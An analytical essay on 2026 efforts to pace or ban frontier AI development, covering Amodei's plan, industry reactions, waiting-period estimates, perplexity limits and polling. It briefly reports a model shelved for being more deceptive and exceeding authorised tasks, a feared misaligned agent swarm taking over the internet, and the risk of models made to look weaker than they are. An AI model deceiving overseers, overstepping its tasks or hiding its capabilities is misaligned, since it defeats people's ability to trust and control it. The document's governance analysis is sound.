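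The United States and China agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. They talked about guardrails without specifying any, and neither proposed a ban.

A dialogue on AI is still some way from a halt. Even the gradual route that Scher and colleagues describe begins with a joint declaration of specific promises, and unspecified guardrails are not yet specific promises, because neither country could tell whether the other was respecting them.

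Khanna's request for inspections would be a larger step than its modest wording suggests. By checking ordinary safety standards at a few data centres, American and Chinese inspectors could learn how much access they need and which secrets they might expose. Gan's model suggests that the cost of monitoring can determine whether a pause is possible, and nobody has yet measured that cost in a real agreement between the two countries. Inspections could let both governments measure it without first agreeing that ASI should never exist.

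## What AI companies, their staff and the public say they would accept

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might then need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

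In effect, they asked for a way to slow or stop AI development but left open when to use it. They did not call for a ban or a pause, name a capability at which work should stop, or promise to slow down themselves. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Such a modest request attracted very senior signers, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signers' personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that companies and countries had to slow together to survive. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, asked for AI development driven by responsibility and thoughtfulness. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the number of signers at more than 1,300. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff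 in 2025, so the signers are probably a large minority.

Some employees would go further. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how common each view is.

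Another idea in those debates was to keep the best models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little to prevent ASI, because an internal model can still help build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Amodei's three steps

Two developments persuaded Amodei to publish his plan on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build newer AI systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident that followed. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

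His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

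Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety.

The American lead over China limits how much time these two steps could gain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because he hoped to gain an extra year or two, and a Chinese company might need only six to 12 months to catch up.

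Amodei's third step is therefore coordination with rivals, including China. According to ABC News, he arranged the possible agreements by difficulty:

1. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one would require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Harder still would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

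He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter an attack. But a speed limit would only postpone ASI, and would be harder to verify than a cap on missiles, which satellites can count.

### Who agreed and who objected

The heads of Anthropic's main American rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz quotes Elon Musk as writing "Dario is right" and Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

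Musk's support should not count for much on its own. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Altman wants AI progress to slow, not stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". His company, OpenAI, has gone a little further. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that it would support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop".

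David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, objected that slowing down would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Berkowitz reports that he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was either an election-season trick or an attempt at regulatory capture, which means getting rules that protect them from competitors.

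Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement. So support from senior scientists does not guarantee support from the person who controls the company.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all companies slow down. A shared slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead even if Amodei's fears were sincere. Embedded evaluators would address part of this objection, but only if they were free to publish their findings and someone else could act on them.

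### What the companies did next

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

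The industry as a whole, however, did not visibly slow down. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the record on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks from 169 to 174, about four months of progress at the average rate since September 2024.

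These releases do not prove that the companies broke their promises. Altman promised only that progress would be slower than it could have been, and outsiders can't observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have moved. Without agreed limits, almost any pace is consistent with that promise.

Anthropic made its commitments more specific on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

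*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

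For a future law, Amodei suggested a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
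|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can hurt a company a good deal in the market without gaining the world much time.

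Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches an equally discouraging result with a simpler calculation. He supposes that only six more generations of models separate today's AI from a loss of control. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. By the same arithmetic, six waits of 90 days would come to about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei hoped for. But this assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers could keep working with the older models, so the AI Futures Project's lower figures are more realistic.

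### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Five months later he signed the employees' statement, which gave the same competitive pressure as a reason for governments to act.

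That February decision was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build such AI first. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so not all of them support a halt.

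Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy. He believes that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them, partly because the companies compete for the same staff. He thinks this pressure is strongest if the company leads the field, but accepts that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are woefully inadequate.

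Some critics want the companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Häggström supports this on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Scott Alexander has argued against it. The disagreement is partly about what would happen if one company stopped alone. A halt by Anthropic might delay AI development by only weeks if rivals hired its staff and continued. But if the halt convinced governments that the danger was real, it might lead to a treaty, which would be worth far more than the company's lead.

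No leading company has tried such a halt, so there is no evidence of how governments would respond. But a company would give up more by halting than by publishing an essay, so a halt would be harder to dismiss as marketing. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

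### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed something more definite than a general slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he wants limits across the industry with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

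exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A rule could ban training any model whose perplexity on an agreed set of texts fell below a certain level.

A limit based on perplexity would have one large advantage over a limit on compute, which weakens as algorithms improve. An algorithm that lowered perplexity would bring a developer to the limit sooner, whatever hardware it used. But perplexity would miss much of what models gain from later training by trial and error, or from reasoning longer about each question. Inspectors would also need to prevent developers from making a model look worse than it is. Governments could use the limit to pace development if they planned to keep moving it, or as a ban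 if they did not.

### What the public says

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought development was too fast, while 8% thought it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

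Neither result measures support for a ban. Someone can think AI is moving too fast but want only better rules for schools or data centres. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with those who are somewhat concerned, and some of the second group might still prefer to take the risk.

Most Americans also favour restraint in polls specifically about superintelligence. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Of these, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults. About 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

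The institute's 64% includes both people who would welcome ASI after ten years of successful safety research and people who never want it. The safety condition also makes the statement easy to accept, since few people want anyone to build a dangerous machine before it is safe. People who accept the statement might still disagree about what would count as proof of safety.

Small changes in wording can move the results by several points. YouGov found in spring 2023 that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause in AI research and 19–23% opposed it, depending on how it framed the question. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral question and estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

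Questions about superintelligence are probably even more sensitive to wording, because many people first meet the idea in the question itself. A pollster who describes a machine that might escape human control will get different answers from one who describes a machine that might cure cancer, even though both descriptions could be accurate. The sponsors of the two polls on superintelligence both favour strong regulation, which is a reason to examine their questions closely but not to ignore the results.

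### What people would give up

In a 2025 survey, Gallup came closer to asking what drawbacks people would accept. It found that 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have given both answers.

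These answers are consistent as long as the United States stays ahead while slowing down. If a Chinese company caught up during an American pause, respondents would have to give up one goal, and the survey can't show which. A treaty that stopped both countries would avoid that choice, but it would end the American lead that most respondents valued.

Slower AI progress would be fairly painless, especially for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. But a ban could also lower the value of people's pensions by reducing technology share prices, and delay medical treatments that general-purpose AI might have found. Enforcing it might one day mean bombing a foreign data centre. The percentages above don't measure whether people would accept these consequences. Pollsters could learn more by naming one of them, telling respondents whether China had joined the ban, and asking again after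 respondents had heard the best arguments on each side.

A ban would also need support outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was reconsidering the race the way American executives were.

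### Support for pacing and support for a ban

Amodei rejects a ban, and in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Unlike a conditional ban, that last promise puts the burden of proof on those who want development to stop. Anthropic would continue until it was itself convinced that safe development was impossible. As long as experts remain divided, Amodei's rule lets development continue, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would forbid it.

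A ban and pacing laws would need many of the same enforcement tools. Embedded evaluators could check for forbidden research as well as careless research. A waiting period that an agency could extend from 90 days to several years would come close to a ban on using new models to build better ones. People who want a ban therefore have good reason to support pacing laws, and Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals.

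But executives may also support pacing because it could prevent a ban. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and cited Sanders's proposal as the more extreme alternative. If moderate rules reassured the public, Congress would be under less pressure to go further. The endorsements of September 2026 are good evidence that company leaders would accept inspections and some delay, but not that any would accept a ban on ASI.
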